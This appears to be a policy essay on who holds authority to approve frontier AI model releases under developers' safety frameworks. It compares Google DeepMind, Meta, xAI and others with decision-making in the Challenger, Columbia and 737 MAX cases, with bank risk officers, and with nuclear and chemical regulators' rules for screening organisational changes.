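| Approving a response plan | Nobody named | Bodies "such as" three named councils | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Approving safeguards before release | Nobody named | "Appropriate corporate governance body" | "Appropriate governance function" | "Appropriate governance function" |
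| Waiving the assessment for a small release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Amending the framework | "We" | "We" | Unnamed bodies review | Unnamed bodies review |

Under version 3.1, a model that reaches no threshold counts as acceptable for release, and the governance function doesn't have to review it. Whoever makes the capability determination (first row) therefore also decides whether the approver gets involved, and no version has identified that person.

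### What "appropriate" leaves open

If the AGI Safety Council now judges safety cases, Google could give that job to a committee of product managers and every sentence of version 3.1 would still be true. There would be no revision to screen, and California's duty to publish and justify material modifications probably wouldn't apply, because Google would not have modified the document.

Someone at Google has to decide which function is appropriate, and that choice gives them considerable power over the outcome. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the right to choose the decider is part of residual control, and the framework doesn't assign it to anyone. The choice could also vary from one release to the next. If one council had doubts about a model, the team that built it could argue that a different council was better suited. The framework wouldn't prevent this, though there is no evidence that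 it has happened at Google.

A decision is also harder to check afterwards if nobody knows who was supposed to make it. In the disputes over GPT-4, Helen Toner could ask for the Deployment Safety Board's approvals because she knew which board to ask about. An employee who doubted a release under version 3.1 would first have to find out whose approval it needed.

### The case for generic titles

Developers have good reasons not to name committees in a public document. Large companies reorganise often, and an outdated name can do more harm than a vague one, because staff may send a report to a council that no longer meets or conclude that nobody has the authority to stop a release. OpenAI's 2023 framework would have had this problem after the reported break-up of the Preparedness team.

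Exact names also lead to trivial amendments. Each time a council changed its name, the company would have to issue a new version and explain it. After many such versions, readers might miss one that removed a council's right to approve releases. The best decider may also depend on the case. A release to twenty trusted testers doesn't need the same approval as a worldwide launch, and a council that understands biology may be a poor judge of cyberattacks.

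Google's three councils may still do exactly what they did before version 3.0 removed them from the framework's text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which recorded the change, cautions that a company can simplify its public text while keeping or even strengthening its internal process. Only people with access to Google's internal documents could check whether that happened here.

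These are good arguments for generic titles, but "appropriate governance function", the phrase in version 3.1, isn't really a title and rules out almost nobody. "Chief AI Officer" is generic, since it stays accurate when a new person takes the job, and a new employee could still use it to work out whom to ask for approval. "A safety council with no members from product teams" is also generic, since it would stay accurate if the council were renamed, and it would still rule out the committee of product managers.

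A company can get most of the benefits of both approaches by using a generic title in the framework and keeping a separate, dated record of which post or council currently holds it. US nuclear plants must keep such a record when their operating rules use generic job titles. If the post or council is renamed, the company only needs to add an entry to the record. It would still need to review each new entry, because moving the decision from a safety council to a product committee would show up only in the record.

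### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

Other large developers differ widely in how clearly they identify who decides. The entries for Microsoft and Amazon in the table below are based on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Those for Meta and xAI are based on the companies' own texts, except for the description of Meta's earlier version.

| Company | Who decides on deployment | Is the role named? | Can the decider delegate? | Change between versions |
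|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Senior executives with authority over risk | By seniority | They hold delegated authority themselves | None during the study |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | Three recipients of reports are named | Not mentioned | None during the study |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk in one passage; Chief AI Officer in another | Yes | No explicit rule, but one passage lets the Director decide alone | Two named posts replace a leadership team |
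| xAI | Nobody named | No | No rule | "Risk owners" move from the section on governance to the one on incidents |

At Amazon, the team that tests a model must report any result above a threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. This requirement doesn't in itself give any of them the power to stop a release.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the clearest of the four about who decides, but it contradicts itself on the most important point, who approves deployment. The Chief AI Officer "and" the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model's risk level before safeguards. After safeguards are in place, the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director may approve deployment. However, a later section on accountability says deployment goes ahead "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer".

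If either can approve, a team that one officer refuses can ask the other. With the error rates used earlier, and if the two officers' errors were independent, that would let through 36% of unsafe models, compared with 20% if the Chief AI Officer's approval were always necessary. The Director works under the Chief AI Officer, so the Chief AI Officer would probably win a dispute about the wording. The Director is also responsible for updates to the framework, and the section on accountability doesn't specify who approves them.

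Meta's revised framework also bears on the argument about generic titles, because Meta is a large company too and chose to identify two roles. The earlier version mentioned only a leadership team. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the revision on April 8, nine days before Google published version 3.1.

xAI went the other way. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August of that year, said that the company designates "risk owners" who are responsible for reducing particular risks, but not who they were or whether they could stop a release. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept the idea in December under the heading "Governance Approach". In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated June 30, risk owners appear only in the section on reporting incidents. The governance section is now two sentences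 about internal structures, legal compliance and regular reviews.

It mattered less that the 2025 versions did not say who decides, because the company had set numerical limits for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. Two people looking at the same results would usually have agreed on whether a model passed, even if they thought the limits were badly chosen.

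The 2026 version has no such numbers. The final decision on whether a model has reached a threshold now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", and xAI will proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". xAI does not specify who determines this. Replacing a numerical limit with judgement gives whoever decides a choice that the earlier text had mostly made in advance. A reviewer who looked only for changes in named deciders would miss this, since xAI had never named one.

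### What a score can measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison of these documents. It scores twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher first scored governance, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

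Anthropic scored highest on governance overall, with 49%, followed by G42, a United Arab Emirates company, with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. Microsoft scored 25%, Amazon 21%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. The median was 20%. These scores cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. Meta's score predates the version with two named posts.

| Criterion | Pattern across the twelve frameworks | Highest score |
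|---|---|---|
| Clear owners for risks | Nine scored 25% or less | Microsoft, 75% |
| Risk committee of managers | Median of 0% | G42, 90% |
| Rules for go or no-go decisions | Ten scored 50% or more | Six companies, 75% |
| Executive risk officer | Median of 0% | Anthropic, 75% |
| Oversight by a board committee | Nine scored 10% or less | OpenAI and Naver, 90% |

Companies did much better at describing how they decide whether to go ahead than at identifying who is responsible for a risk. By combining the best score on each governance criterion, the researchers calculated that a company could reach 75% just by copying what others already do. This suggests that developers could describe their governance far more fully without inventing anything. G42, for example, lists the four posts that make up its governance board. (SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so its high scores there are less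 surprising.)

The scores have another weakness as evidence of who decides, because they can depend more on whether a body exists than on what rights it has. Anthropic scored 75% for having an oversight body outside the board, the LTBT, although under version 2.2 the LTBT received notice of decisions and could not block them. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory committee, the SAG, even though the chief executive can decide without it. The study does give OpenAI only 50% on a separate criterion about challenging management. A revision that turned an approver into an adviser might therefore lower a framework's score only slightly, or even raise it if the new text described the adviser's work in more detail.

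The researchers acknowledge that they scored what the frameworks promise, not what the companies do or how well they do it. A company therefore gets a low score if its public document is short, even if its private procedures are careful, and a high score for detailed promises even if it ignores them. They cite xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model and its tests) after committing to share evaluation results.

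Independent audits could close part of this gap, but an auditor needs to know who was supposed to decide. G42 has promised annual external audits of its compliance, and its framework lists the four members of its governance board, so an auditor could check whether they took part in a decision. An auditor at Google would first need an internal document that identified the appropriate governance function on the day of the release.

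## Evidence from spaceflight, aviation and banking

AI developers have had safety frameworks for only about three years and rarely publish who made a particular decision, so there is little evidence from AI development itself about what happens when the decider changes. Spaceflight, aviation and banking have longer records, which include cases where the written standard stayed much the same but the people applying it changed.

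### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs almost hour by hour how NASA decided to launch in freezing weather.

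NASA's launch criteria set no minimum temperature for the joint. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. On a conference call with NASA, Joe Kilminster, the vice-president who signed Thiokol's flight documents, said he couldn't recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, an engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said the recommendation appalled him. But he also said he wouldn't launch over the contractor's objection, so Thiokol had something close to a veto at that point.

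Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk privately for about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw they were getting nowhere. Four managers made the final decision. One of them, Robert Lund, was the vice-president of engineering and had presented the recommendation to wait. Another, Jerald Mason, told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the call resumed, Kilminster recommended launching.

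Thiokol ran no new tests in that half-hour, and the launch criteria didn't change. The managers discussed older tests in which O-rings had sealed even with large pieces cut out of them. Boisjoly testified that no engineer ever spoke in favour of launching. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position, against the views of its engineers, "to accommodate a major customer".

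This is close to a direct comparison of two deciders, but nobody had changed the formal rules. Kilminster always signed for the company, and Boisjoly accepted that managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer's advice. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the engineers lost real authority but had never held formal authority.

Lund's role also complicates the comparison, because he recommended first against launching and then for it. He testified that NASA normally made Thiokol prove that a booster was ready to fly, but that evening he tried to prove that it wasn't ready and couldn't. The change in default, from waiting unless a launch was shown to be safe to launching unless it was shown to be dangerous, may have mattered as much as the change in who was deciding.

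The gap in the launch criteria also affected which NASA officials took part. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle office at Marshall, chose not to tell Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the whole shuttle programme, about the dispute. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, spoke to Aldrich at about 11:30 that night. They talked mainly about the booster recovery ships, which were heading back towards shore in rough seas, and briefly about ice on the launch pad, but apparently not about the O-rings. Mulloy later said that the O-ring question belonged at his level because the launch broke no criterion and needed no waiver. Google DeepMind's framework similarly doesn't require a model that reaches no threshold to go to the governance function.

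Aldrich testified that he hadn't known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and the senior official in charge of space flight. The launch director said he would have waited for 53°F if he had known. People may be wrong after an accident about what they would have done before it, but the commission also thought the decision-makers would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts.

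In July 1985, after O-ring damage on a previous flight, Mulloy had placed a formal constraint on further launches, which he himself then waived for six flights in a row. Aldrich and his superior didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. NASA's safety staff could not have raised the matter on the night of the call because, the Rogers Commission found, nobody had thought to invite them.

### Columbia and the power to waive

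The shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers refused.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced part of the problem to NASA's response to the Challenger accident. The Rogers Commission had recommended an independent safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created a safety office in 1986, but its head didn't get that authority and was in effect an adviser. Safety staff elsewhere in NASA still got their funding from the programmes they were checking.

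The shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and all waivers of those requirements. By 2003, it had 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. More than 36% of them had gone ten years without a review. The programme could exempt one part after another without loosening the written requirements.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found a conflict of interest in the team that managed the flight. The team's chair, Linda Ham, was due to manage launch integration for the next mission and wanted to avoid delaying it. Treating the foam as a serious danger would have risked that delay.

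The people who supplied the evidence had changed too. Boeing had recently moved the job of estimating debris damage from a team in California to one in Houston, and few of the experienced engineers were willing to relocate. In October 2002, the shuttle programme had predicted that moving Boeing's work would increase the risk to missions through the end of 2003. Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers did the analysis without guidance from California. They used the same model, called Crater, on a piece of foam 400 times larger than the objects it was designed for. The California engineers might have warned against this.

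The board recommended a new technical authority, independent of the shuttle programme. It would be responsible for the technical requirements, be the only body that could waive them, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying that the programme "should not be deciding its own margins".

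NASA first gave this authority to individual experts called warrant holders, who were paid from a separate budget and didn't report to programme managers. An outside task group judged that NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to a status report on SpaceRef. In 2006, under a new administrator, NASA began moving the authority to its centres' existing engineering departments, which were also outside the programmes' chain of command.

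NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explain the version that the agency adopted in 2007. It gave the technical authorities less than the board had recommended.

| Question | Shuttle programme in 2003 | Board's recommendation | NASA's 2007 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can waive an agency technical requirement? | The programme | The technical authority alone | The technical authority, but the programme can appeal |
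| Who can waive a technical requirement that the programme set for itself? | The programme | The technical authority alone | Usually the programme, after hearing the technical authority |
| Who pays the people who check? | Largely the programme | NASA headquarters | A budget separate from the programme |
| Can the programme go ahead during a dispute? | It controlled the decision | The authority verifies launch readiness | Generally yes, "at risk", after telling the next level up |

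The second row matters because the technical authority's check protects NASA's written standard, but not the additional caution that someone closer to the work thought necessary. Suppose that NASA requires a certain safety margin for a pressure tank, and a project adds extra margin because the tank's technology is new. Under the 2007 rules, the project can later remove the extra margin on its own, but needs the technical authority's approval to go below NASA's minimum.

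It is hard to tell whether the new authority made flights safer. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 shuttle flights and none in the remaining 22. But if the risk had stayed at 2 in 113 per flight, the chance of all 22 returning safely would still have been about 68%. NASA also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, so even a much longer run of safe flights wouldn't have shown whether changing who granted waivers helped.

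More recent events suggest that a separate authority isn't enough. In 2024, thruster failures on Boeing's Starliner capsule led NASA to bring it home without its two astronauts, who returned safely on another spacecraft. Michigan Public (2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, considered decision-making and leadership, not hardware, the most troubling failure. An inquiry into the mission described leaders as "overly risk-tolerant". The same month, NASA announced that its safety panel had listed technical authority among the factors behind the agency's biggest challenges. NASA had kept the idea of a separate authority for two decades and had clarified its rules on it in December 2023.

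### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed manufacturers' employees to check, on its behalf, that aircraft designs meet its rules. It used to appoint these engineers itself, and they dealt directly with its specialists. In 2005 it created organization designation authorization, a system in which the FAA authorises a company as a whole and the company selects and supervises the engineers. Boeing joined in 2009. The engineers still applied the FAA's certification standards, so this was an authority shift with little change in the standards. It mainly changed the terms on which the approvers work, which is the last column of an authority table.

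Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's majority staff, examined how the aircraft had won approval.

Some of the approving engineers had asked questions about MCAS and got no answer, according to a fact sheet from the House Transportation Committee (2020). Others couldn't discuss it effectively with FAA specialists because they had to go through Boeing's managers. In an internal Boeing survey, 39% of these engineers said they felt "undue pressure" from management. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 an engineer acting for the FAA raised a concern inside Boeing but didn't pass it on to the agency.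 The design didn't change adequately as a result.

This is good evidence that the new arrangement exposed the engineers to pressure and limited what reached the regulator, but weaker evidence that the old arrangement would have prevented the crashes. The engineers the FAA appointed under the old arrangement also worked for Boeing and could have felt pressure, and the survey has no earlier figure to compare with the 39%.

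Keeping decisions inside the FAA wouldn't necessarily have helped either. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) summarises the committee's finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". In January 2020, a panel appointed by the transportation secretary judged the delegation system effective and advised the government to keep it.

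Congress changed the arrangement in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, but didn't end delegation. Boeing still employs and selects the engineers, but since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve new ones who work on designs. The law also prohibits supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with these engineers' work, and requires the FAA to assign its own specialists to advise them.

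Problems continued after the law passed. In 2021, the Senate Commerce Committee reported that the FAA office overseeing Boeing was still investigating undue pressure on these engineers. The committee also described an employee at another company who was responsible for both testing engines on the FAA's behalf and preparing them to pass. The FAA's power to approve new engineers hadn't yet taken effect, so these findings weren't a fair test of that part of the law.

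An expert panel required by law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference by reorganising how it managed the engineers. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide who loses work in a downturn. A rule about who approves the engineers doesn't help much if someone else can quietly punish them for an unwelcome decision.

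### Risk officers at banks

A bank's chief risk officer monitors how much the bank could lose and can challenge executives who want to take more risk. Some of these officers report to the chief executive and others to the board. Researchers can compare many banks, including those that came through a crisis well, which isn't possible in an accident inquiry.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, studied US banks during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly higher stock returns and return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' investment) than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else.

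This reporting line may be a sign of a bank's caution rather than its cause, because a cautious board might both want to hear from the risk officer directly and avoid risky mortgages for its own reasons. General good governance doesn't easily explain the study's result, since more familiar signs of it, such as an independent board, mostly had no significant link with performance in the crisis or even a negative one. The results also concern shareholders' money, whereas a safety framework mainly protects people outside the company.

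In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) followed about 70 large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010 and built an index of how strong and independent each one's risk management was. The index includes whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its best-paid executives, and how often the board's risk committee met. Companies with a higher score before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on their worst days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

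That time lag makes it less likely that low risk led to the high score, but a lasting preference for caution could still explain both. The index also mostly measures the officer's standing in the company, not the right to approve or block anything. A well-paid risk officer might have a great deal of influence but no authority to make decisions.

By contrast, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), a later study of 157 large US banks over the same years, found that banks increased their holdings of new and risky derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin suggest that many risk officers saw their job as getting the best return for a given level of risk, not as reducing risk, and that trading managers policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for policing them. Garfagnini and colleagues make a similar point about second reviewers.

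The two findings could both be true, because creating a post is different from giving it power, and holding more derivatives doesn't always mean larger losses. Still, they are reason to doubt any simple claim that adding a risk officer makes a company safer.

The best test comes from ordinary lending. Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, analysed more than 75,000 mortgage applications at one large bank, where loan officers could approve some applications alone but others also needed approval from the risk management department. A sharp cut-off determined which applications needed the second approval, and the bank moved it during the study period. Applicants just on either side of the cut-off were nearly identical, so a sharp difference in how their loans turned out most likely came from who had to approve them. The move also let Berg compare similar applications from before and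 after the change. Berg found that the risk managers' involvement reduced the default rate by more than half.

Every loan came from the same bank, which largely removes the problem of better banks choosing better arrangements. The design also tests a formal right to approve loans, not just a title or a reporting line. The result applies most directly to applications near the cut-off. It doesn't show that every extra approval requirement is worthwhile, because risk managers can also turn away applicants who would have repaid.

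### What inquiries leave out

Commissions investigate disasters, so they mostly hear from overruled experts who turned out to be right. All six flights for which Mulloy waived the O-ring constraint returned safely. An inquiry into one of those flights could have found that the same person set and waived the constraint, and called this sensible management. To know how dangerous this arrangement is, we would also need to count the successes, including the times managers rightly overruled worried engineers.

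Hindsight also affects what witnesses remember. One Marshall manager recalled hearing a recommendation to delay on the first call with Thiokol, while Reinartz recalled only questions that needed more work. Later accounts aren't always independent confirmation. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the Rogers Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident.

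Inquiries are more reliable about the order of events. Thiokol recommended waiting for 53°F in its charts from that evening, then recommended launching in Kilminster's fax later that night. These documents show, without relying on witnesses' memories, that the company reversed itself within hours under the same launch criteria. They can't show how often a change of decider has this effect, or whether Challenger would have survived if a particular official had been in charge.

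Aviation may offer a better comparison. In September 2025, the FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing final safety certificates for some newly built 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with the agency. The aircraft came from the same factories and had to meet the same requirements. If both kept comparable records of the defects they found, researchers could compare the FAA's decisions with Boeing's without waiting for a crash.

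The choice of decider could matter more or less at an AI developer than at these organisations. A bank learns from thousands of loans which of its decisions were mistakes, while a company that releases a few frontier models a year gets very little feedback about catastrophic risk. The company therefore has to rely more on the decider's judgement, which should make the choice of decider more important. But the risk managers in Berg's study may have been good at spotting bad loans because they had seen so many, and nobody has comparable experience with AI catastrophes.

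The evidence still supports the limited claim that changing who must approve a decision can change the result, even if the written standard stays the same. In the mortgage study, the effect was large. The direction of the effect is less predictable because it depends on what the new decider knows and wants, and on who can punish a refusal. We can't use the 50% reduction in defaults to estimate how many unsafe AI models a second approver would stop.

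## How regulators screen changes of organisation

Regulators of nuclear plants, chemical plants and banks require companies to assess or report many changes in who decides, even when every technical limit stays the same. They do this without waiting for proof that a particular change is dangerous. Some regulators must agree before a change takes effect, while others only require a record of it.

### Two tests for US nuclear plants

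The owner of a US nuclear plant often changes its equipment, procedures and staff, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews only some of these changes in advance. Whether a change needs advance review depends mostly on two federal rules, one for technical changes and one for changes to the people who check the work.

The technical rule is section 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, in eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations. It lists eight criteria, and the owner needs a licence amendment before making a change that meets any of them. Four cover changes that would more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of a known accident, or the likelihood or consequences of an equipment malfunction. Two cover changes that could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. The last two cover design limits for the barriers that hold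 in radioactive material, and the methods used to analyse safety.

An engineer who wants to replace a pump can work through this list, because pumps have failure rates and the plant's safety analysis shows what happens when one stops. The list is much harder to apply to a proposal that the maintenance manager should sign off repairs instead of the quality manager.

Changes like that usually come under section 50.54(a), which covers a plant's quality assurance programme, the system of inspections, audits and approvals that checks whether people did safety work properly. The NRC has accepted a written description of each plant's programme. According to eCFR's *Fire protection*, the owner may change this description without prior approval if the change "does not reduce the commitments" in it. If a change does reduce them, the owner must submit it to the NRC first.

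The rule then lists six changes, besides editorial corrections, that don't count as reductions. Three of them concern organisation. An owner may replace specific job titles with generic ones that "clearly denote the position function", and may use generic organisation charts to show authorities and responsibilities. Most importantly, it may reorganise, provided that the people who do quality assurance keep the "requisite authority and organizational freedom, including sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety.

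Section 50.59 doesn't apply where another regulation has more specific criteria for a change. The NRC's 2001 guide for inspectors, *Changes, Tests and Experiments*, gives changes to quality assurance procedures under 50.54(a) as an example. A reorganisation therefore isn't exempt from review just because nobody can show that it makes an accident more likely. A proposal that changes both equipment and approvals may have to go through the processes under both rules.

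### Why the NRC kept the tests apart

In 1995 the nuclear industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, petitioned the NRC to merge the two tests by judging changes to quality assurance against the technical criteria then in 50.59. It complained of long arguments about what counted as a reduction in commitment, and put the cost to the industry at more than $1 million a year. It also said some owners had put off improvements because getting them approved took so much work.

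The institute gave five examples of changes that shouldn't need approval. The first two were a change in the level at which managers approve procedures and a change in the company's organisation. The institute's argument is much like the one for letting an AI developer change its approvers freely while the thresholds stay the same.

The NRC's *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (1999) rejected the central idea. The agency explained that an owner can work out how a hardware change affects the availability of safety equipment, but that nobody could determine the effect of a change in organisational responsibilities "with any degree of certainty". The institute had offered no method for doing so, the NRC had none, and its staff knew of no data linking organisational changes to equipment availability. The agency was also concerned that the industry's draft guidance treated some of these changes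 as administrative and unrelated to safety.

The NRC does not exempt a change from review just because its effect on safety can't be measured. It asks whether the people who check the work still have the authority and independence to do it, which someone can answer by looking at the organisation. AI developers have the same measurement problem, since nobody knows how often the executives who approve releases make errors.

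But the NRC agreed that the old rule was too strict, and in April 1999 it introduced the six exemptions. None of them is specifically for changes in the level of approval, which were the industry's first example. An owner can make such a change freely only if it fits an exemption or doesn't reduce a commitment.

The NRC's *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (2000) records that participants at a June 2000 workshop said the exemptions had already made the rule much less burdensome, and that the institute withdrew the rest of its petition. Part 53, a new set of rules for commercial reactors, keeps the compromise, repeating the organisational exemption almost word for word. The section reproduced in eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information* also refers explicitly to changes in "the facility, procedures, or organizations", where 50.59 mentions only the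 facility and procedures.

This shows that the industry found the narrower version of the screen tolerable, although it would have had good reason to complain about a pointless review. It does not prove that the screen has prevented an accident.

### A safety officer loses a veto

Suppose the nuclear rule applied to an AI developer's safety framework instead of a quality assurance programme, and a regulator had accepted the current framework. Under that framework, the chief safety officer approves a model's safeguards before release. The company now proposes that the head of product approve them "after consulting the chief safety officer". The proposal would not change any threshold or required safeguard.

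The technical questions don't help in assessing this revision. If a reviewer asks whether it would more than minimally increase the frequency of a catastrophe, the company can say that it expects the head of product to be just as careful, and nobody can show otherwise. Under the nuclear rules, though, 50.54(a) would cover the revision, and the reviewer would first ask whether it reduces a commitment. It does, because the company had promised that a release would wait for the safety officer's consent and now promises only to hear the officer's opinion.

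The reviewer then looks for an exemption. The edit isn't a correction of style, and the exemption for generic titles doesn't apply because the new title describes a different job. The company might claim the exemption for reorganisations because the safety officer still has the same staff, budget and access to test results. But the revision fails on authority because the officer can no longer stop a release. The person who now can fails on independence from schedule because they are responsible for getting products out on time.

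The company would therefore have to send the regulator the affected pages, with a letter explaining why it is making the change and why it thinks the revised programme still meets the underlying standard. The regulator could still approve the change, for example if a separate safety board must also approve every release, so that the officer's veto adds little. The rule only requires the company to explain this to the regulator before the change takes effect.

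Small differences in the revision lead to different answers:

| Proposed revision | Likely result under 50.54(a) |
|---|---|
| The head of product approves after consulting the safety officer | Prior approval needed |
| Approval passes to a head of assurance who is just as independent of product teams | Exempt; the company reports it later |
| The safety officer keeps the approval but now works under the head of product | Prior approval probably needed |
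| "Vice-president, safety assurance" becomes "head of safety", with the same duties | Exempt; the company reports it later |

In the third row, the sentence about who approves stays the same, but the nuclear rule can still apply to the change because its condition covers independence as well as the formal right to approve. Google DeepMind's "appropriate governance function" would be unlikely to qualify for the exemption in the fourth row, since it doesn't name a particular function.

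Under the inspectors' guide, reviewers must also consider each change separately unless the changes depend on one another, so an owner can't use an improvement in one place to avoid review of a weakening elsewhere. The NRC wrote this requirement for technical changes, but it would suit frameworks too. A developer that gave its board a new veto and removed its safety officer's veto in the same revision would have to account for the removal separately.

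### What the nuclear rule can miss

The plant's owner first judges whether a change reduces a commitment. An owner who wrongly thinks a reorganisation is exempt will go ahead with it, and the NRC may find out only from a later report or an inspection. A company's screening of its own changes is weaker than screening by someone who gains nothing from finding them exempt.

The rule also treats a proposed change as accepted if the NRC hasn't replied 60 days after receiving it. This protects owners from a slow regulator, but it also lets an overworked office approve a reduction by not replying.

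The rule mainly protects the people who check work, not everyone who makes decisions at a plant. Other regulations cover some of the rest. A regulation in the eCFR requires a plant's fire protection plan to identify the responsible positions and state the authority delegated to each, which is close to a small authority table. A plant also needs prior approval for changes that would make the responsibility matrix in its security contingency plan less effective. Nobody may transfer control of a licence, even indirectly, without the NRC's written consent. At an AI company, a rule like this last one could cover a change in who controls the board.

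The NRC is revising the wider system. In July 2026 it proposed *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a package of just over 550 pages according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The proposal would let owners use numerical risk estimates to show that a technical change has no more than a minimal effect under 50.59, and would give some applicants a streamlined alternative to the existing quality assurance standard. Its list of major provisions contains no change to the organisational exemption. The package was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under the same presidential order.

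### Grading a reorganisation by what could go wrong

British nuclear sites have a rule specifically for reorganisations. Licence Condition 36, a standard condition of every site licence, requires the operator to control any change to its organisational structure or resources that may affect safety. It covers staff cuts and outsourcing as well as changes in authority, so it is considerably broader than the American test.

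The operator must classify each change by its safety significance and write a justification proportionate to that significance. Guidance from the regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), bases the classification on how badly the change could affect safety if the operator planned it or carried it out poorly. People who propose a reorganisation nearly always expect it to work, so if they could grade it by the result they expect, almost every change would get the lowest grade.

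An AI developer might want to replace two approvers with one, believing that the remaining officer will be more careful without shared responsibility. Under the British approach, the company would have to grade the change by what happens if that belief is wrong. One mistaken officer could then release a dangerous model, so the change would belong in a high category whatever the argument for it. Renaming a committee would go in a low category and need little more than a note.

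Nuclear site operators handle minor changes themselves and send the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) the documents for more significant ones where their arrangements require this. But ONR can order an operator to halt a reorganisation, and the operator then can't resume it without ONR's consent. The operator also keeps a "baseline" of the posts and skills it needs to run the site safely, which a reviewer can compare with the new structure, but few AI developers publish anything similar.

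Grading requires judgement about safety significance, which brings back some of the difficulty that the NRC avoided by asking about authority and independence. Two reviewers could put the same change in different categories. This may do little harm if both categories lead to some review, but much more if the lowest category leads to none.

### Chemical plants and the 2009 memorandum

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) came to cover organisational change by interpreting an existing standard. The standard, which applies to plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals, has required "management of change" since 1992. Before altering a process, an employer must set out the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. The rule covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment,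 procedures and facilities, but doesn't mention organisation.

The gap drew attention after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in March 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and recommended that OSHA amend the standard to cover mergers, reorganisations, staffing changes and budget cuts that could affect process safety. OSHA did not amend the standard, but in a memorandum of March 31, 2009, it told its regional offices that organisational changes could trigger the existing rule when they affected plant operations.

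The memorandum covers only organisational changes linked to the plant. A merger that changes only the company's name doesn't trigger a review. But if the new owner removes a shift supervisor who had to authorise the restart of a unit, the plant's operating procedures have to change, and the employer must assess the effect first. By the same reasoning, changing who decides in a safety framework changes the procedure for releasing a model, even though the model and the tests stay the same.

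The standard also exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the old one's specification. The organisational equivalent is roughly a new person in an unchanged post, although the new person may have less relevant experience. NASA's shuttle programme had this problem when Boeing moved its debris analysis to a less experienced team.

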